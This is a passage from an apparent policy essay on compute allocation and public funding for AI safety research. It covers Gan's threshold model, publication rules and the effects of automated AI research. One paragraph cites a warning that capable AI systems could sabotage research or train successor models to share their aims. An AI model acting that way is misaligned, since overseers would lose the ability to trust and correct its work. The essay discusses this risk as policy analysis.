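- If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking some away causes less delay, so it should always contribute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may already be above that level.
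- If extra compute quickly becomes less valuable to customers as they get more of it, taking it away when they have little hurts them more. Under one version of this assumption, the threshold rises to 240%, which no customer share can reach, so capability research should always contribute.
- If extra compute keeps more of its value, the threshold can fall to 43%, and it is cheaper to take the compute from customers in both of Gan's cases.
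- If the regulator lets customers lose about three times as much service, the threshold rises above 100%. Customers would have so little compute left that taking more from them would be very costly.

Gan's model is therefore better for finding out what a regulator needs to know than for deciding who should pay. It also assumes that the regulator can see how a lab uses its compute and can enforce the rules.

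Public funding and compute rules both face the objection that safety research can make AI more powerful. The AI Futures Project's rules allow 25% of compute for safety and 5% for capabilities. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, which would double the effective capability effort.

It proposes to solve this by making companies publish all results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The same spillovers that discourage companies from paying for safety research would discourage them from cheating. But a company might keep its best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful.

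Gan's work on a single lab leaves out competition. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), considers several labs that create one shared danger. If they all published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead through its own research, and each would have reason to consider all the danger it created. Labs that kept some findings private would again have a reason to race. Publishing only safety findings would not have the same effect, so publicly funded safety research would not end the race by itself. A government that encouraged labs to share capability findings would also have to consider that foreign competitors could use them.

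### What changes when AI does the research

AI systems already do some AI research, including at Anthropic. As they do more of it, a shortage of trained people will limit safety research less, and a shortage of compute will limit it more. A government can rent compute much faster than universities can train researchers, so automation makes a large increase in spending more practical. Public funders might then need to shift much of each grant from salaries to computing.

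People would still have to choose the questions and decide which answers to trust. The AI Futures Project warns that capable AI systems could sabotage research or train the next model to share their aims. It suggests that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under this rule, the public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, so university researchers could work with tools as good as those the labs use, if they had enough compute to run them.

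IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government encourage companies to move compute and staff out of the riskiest work, but only if automated research becomes dangerous enough. Companies could use these resources to make automated research safer, help society withstand AI's dangers, or find new uses for existing AI. This would provide people and compute for safety research when the need was greatest, but outside researchers would benefit only if companies shared those resources.

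Public funders may also have to work faster. Some of the Alignment Project's grants last two years, longer than the 18 months in Gan's scenario, so a team that started when AI could already automate coding might finish too late. Gan's finding that early research is the most valuable supports paying for it before then, but that finding depends partly on early discoveries remaining useful for much more capable models. If those discoveries soon become outdated, a government would lose less by waiting, provided it could pay for compute quickly when needed.
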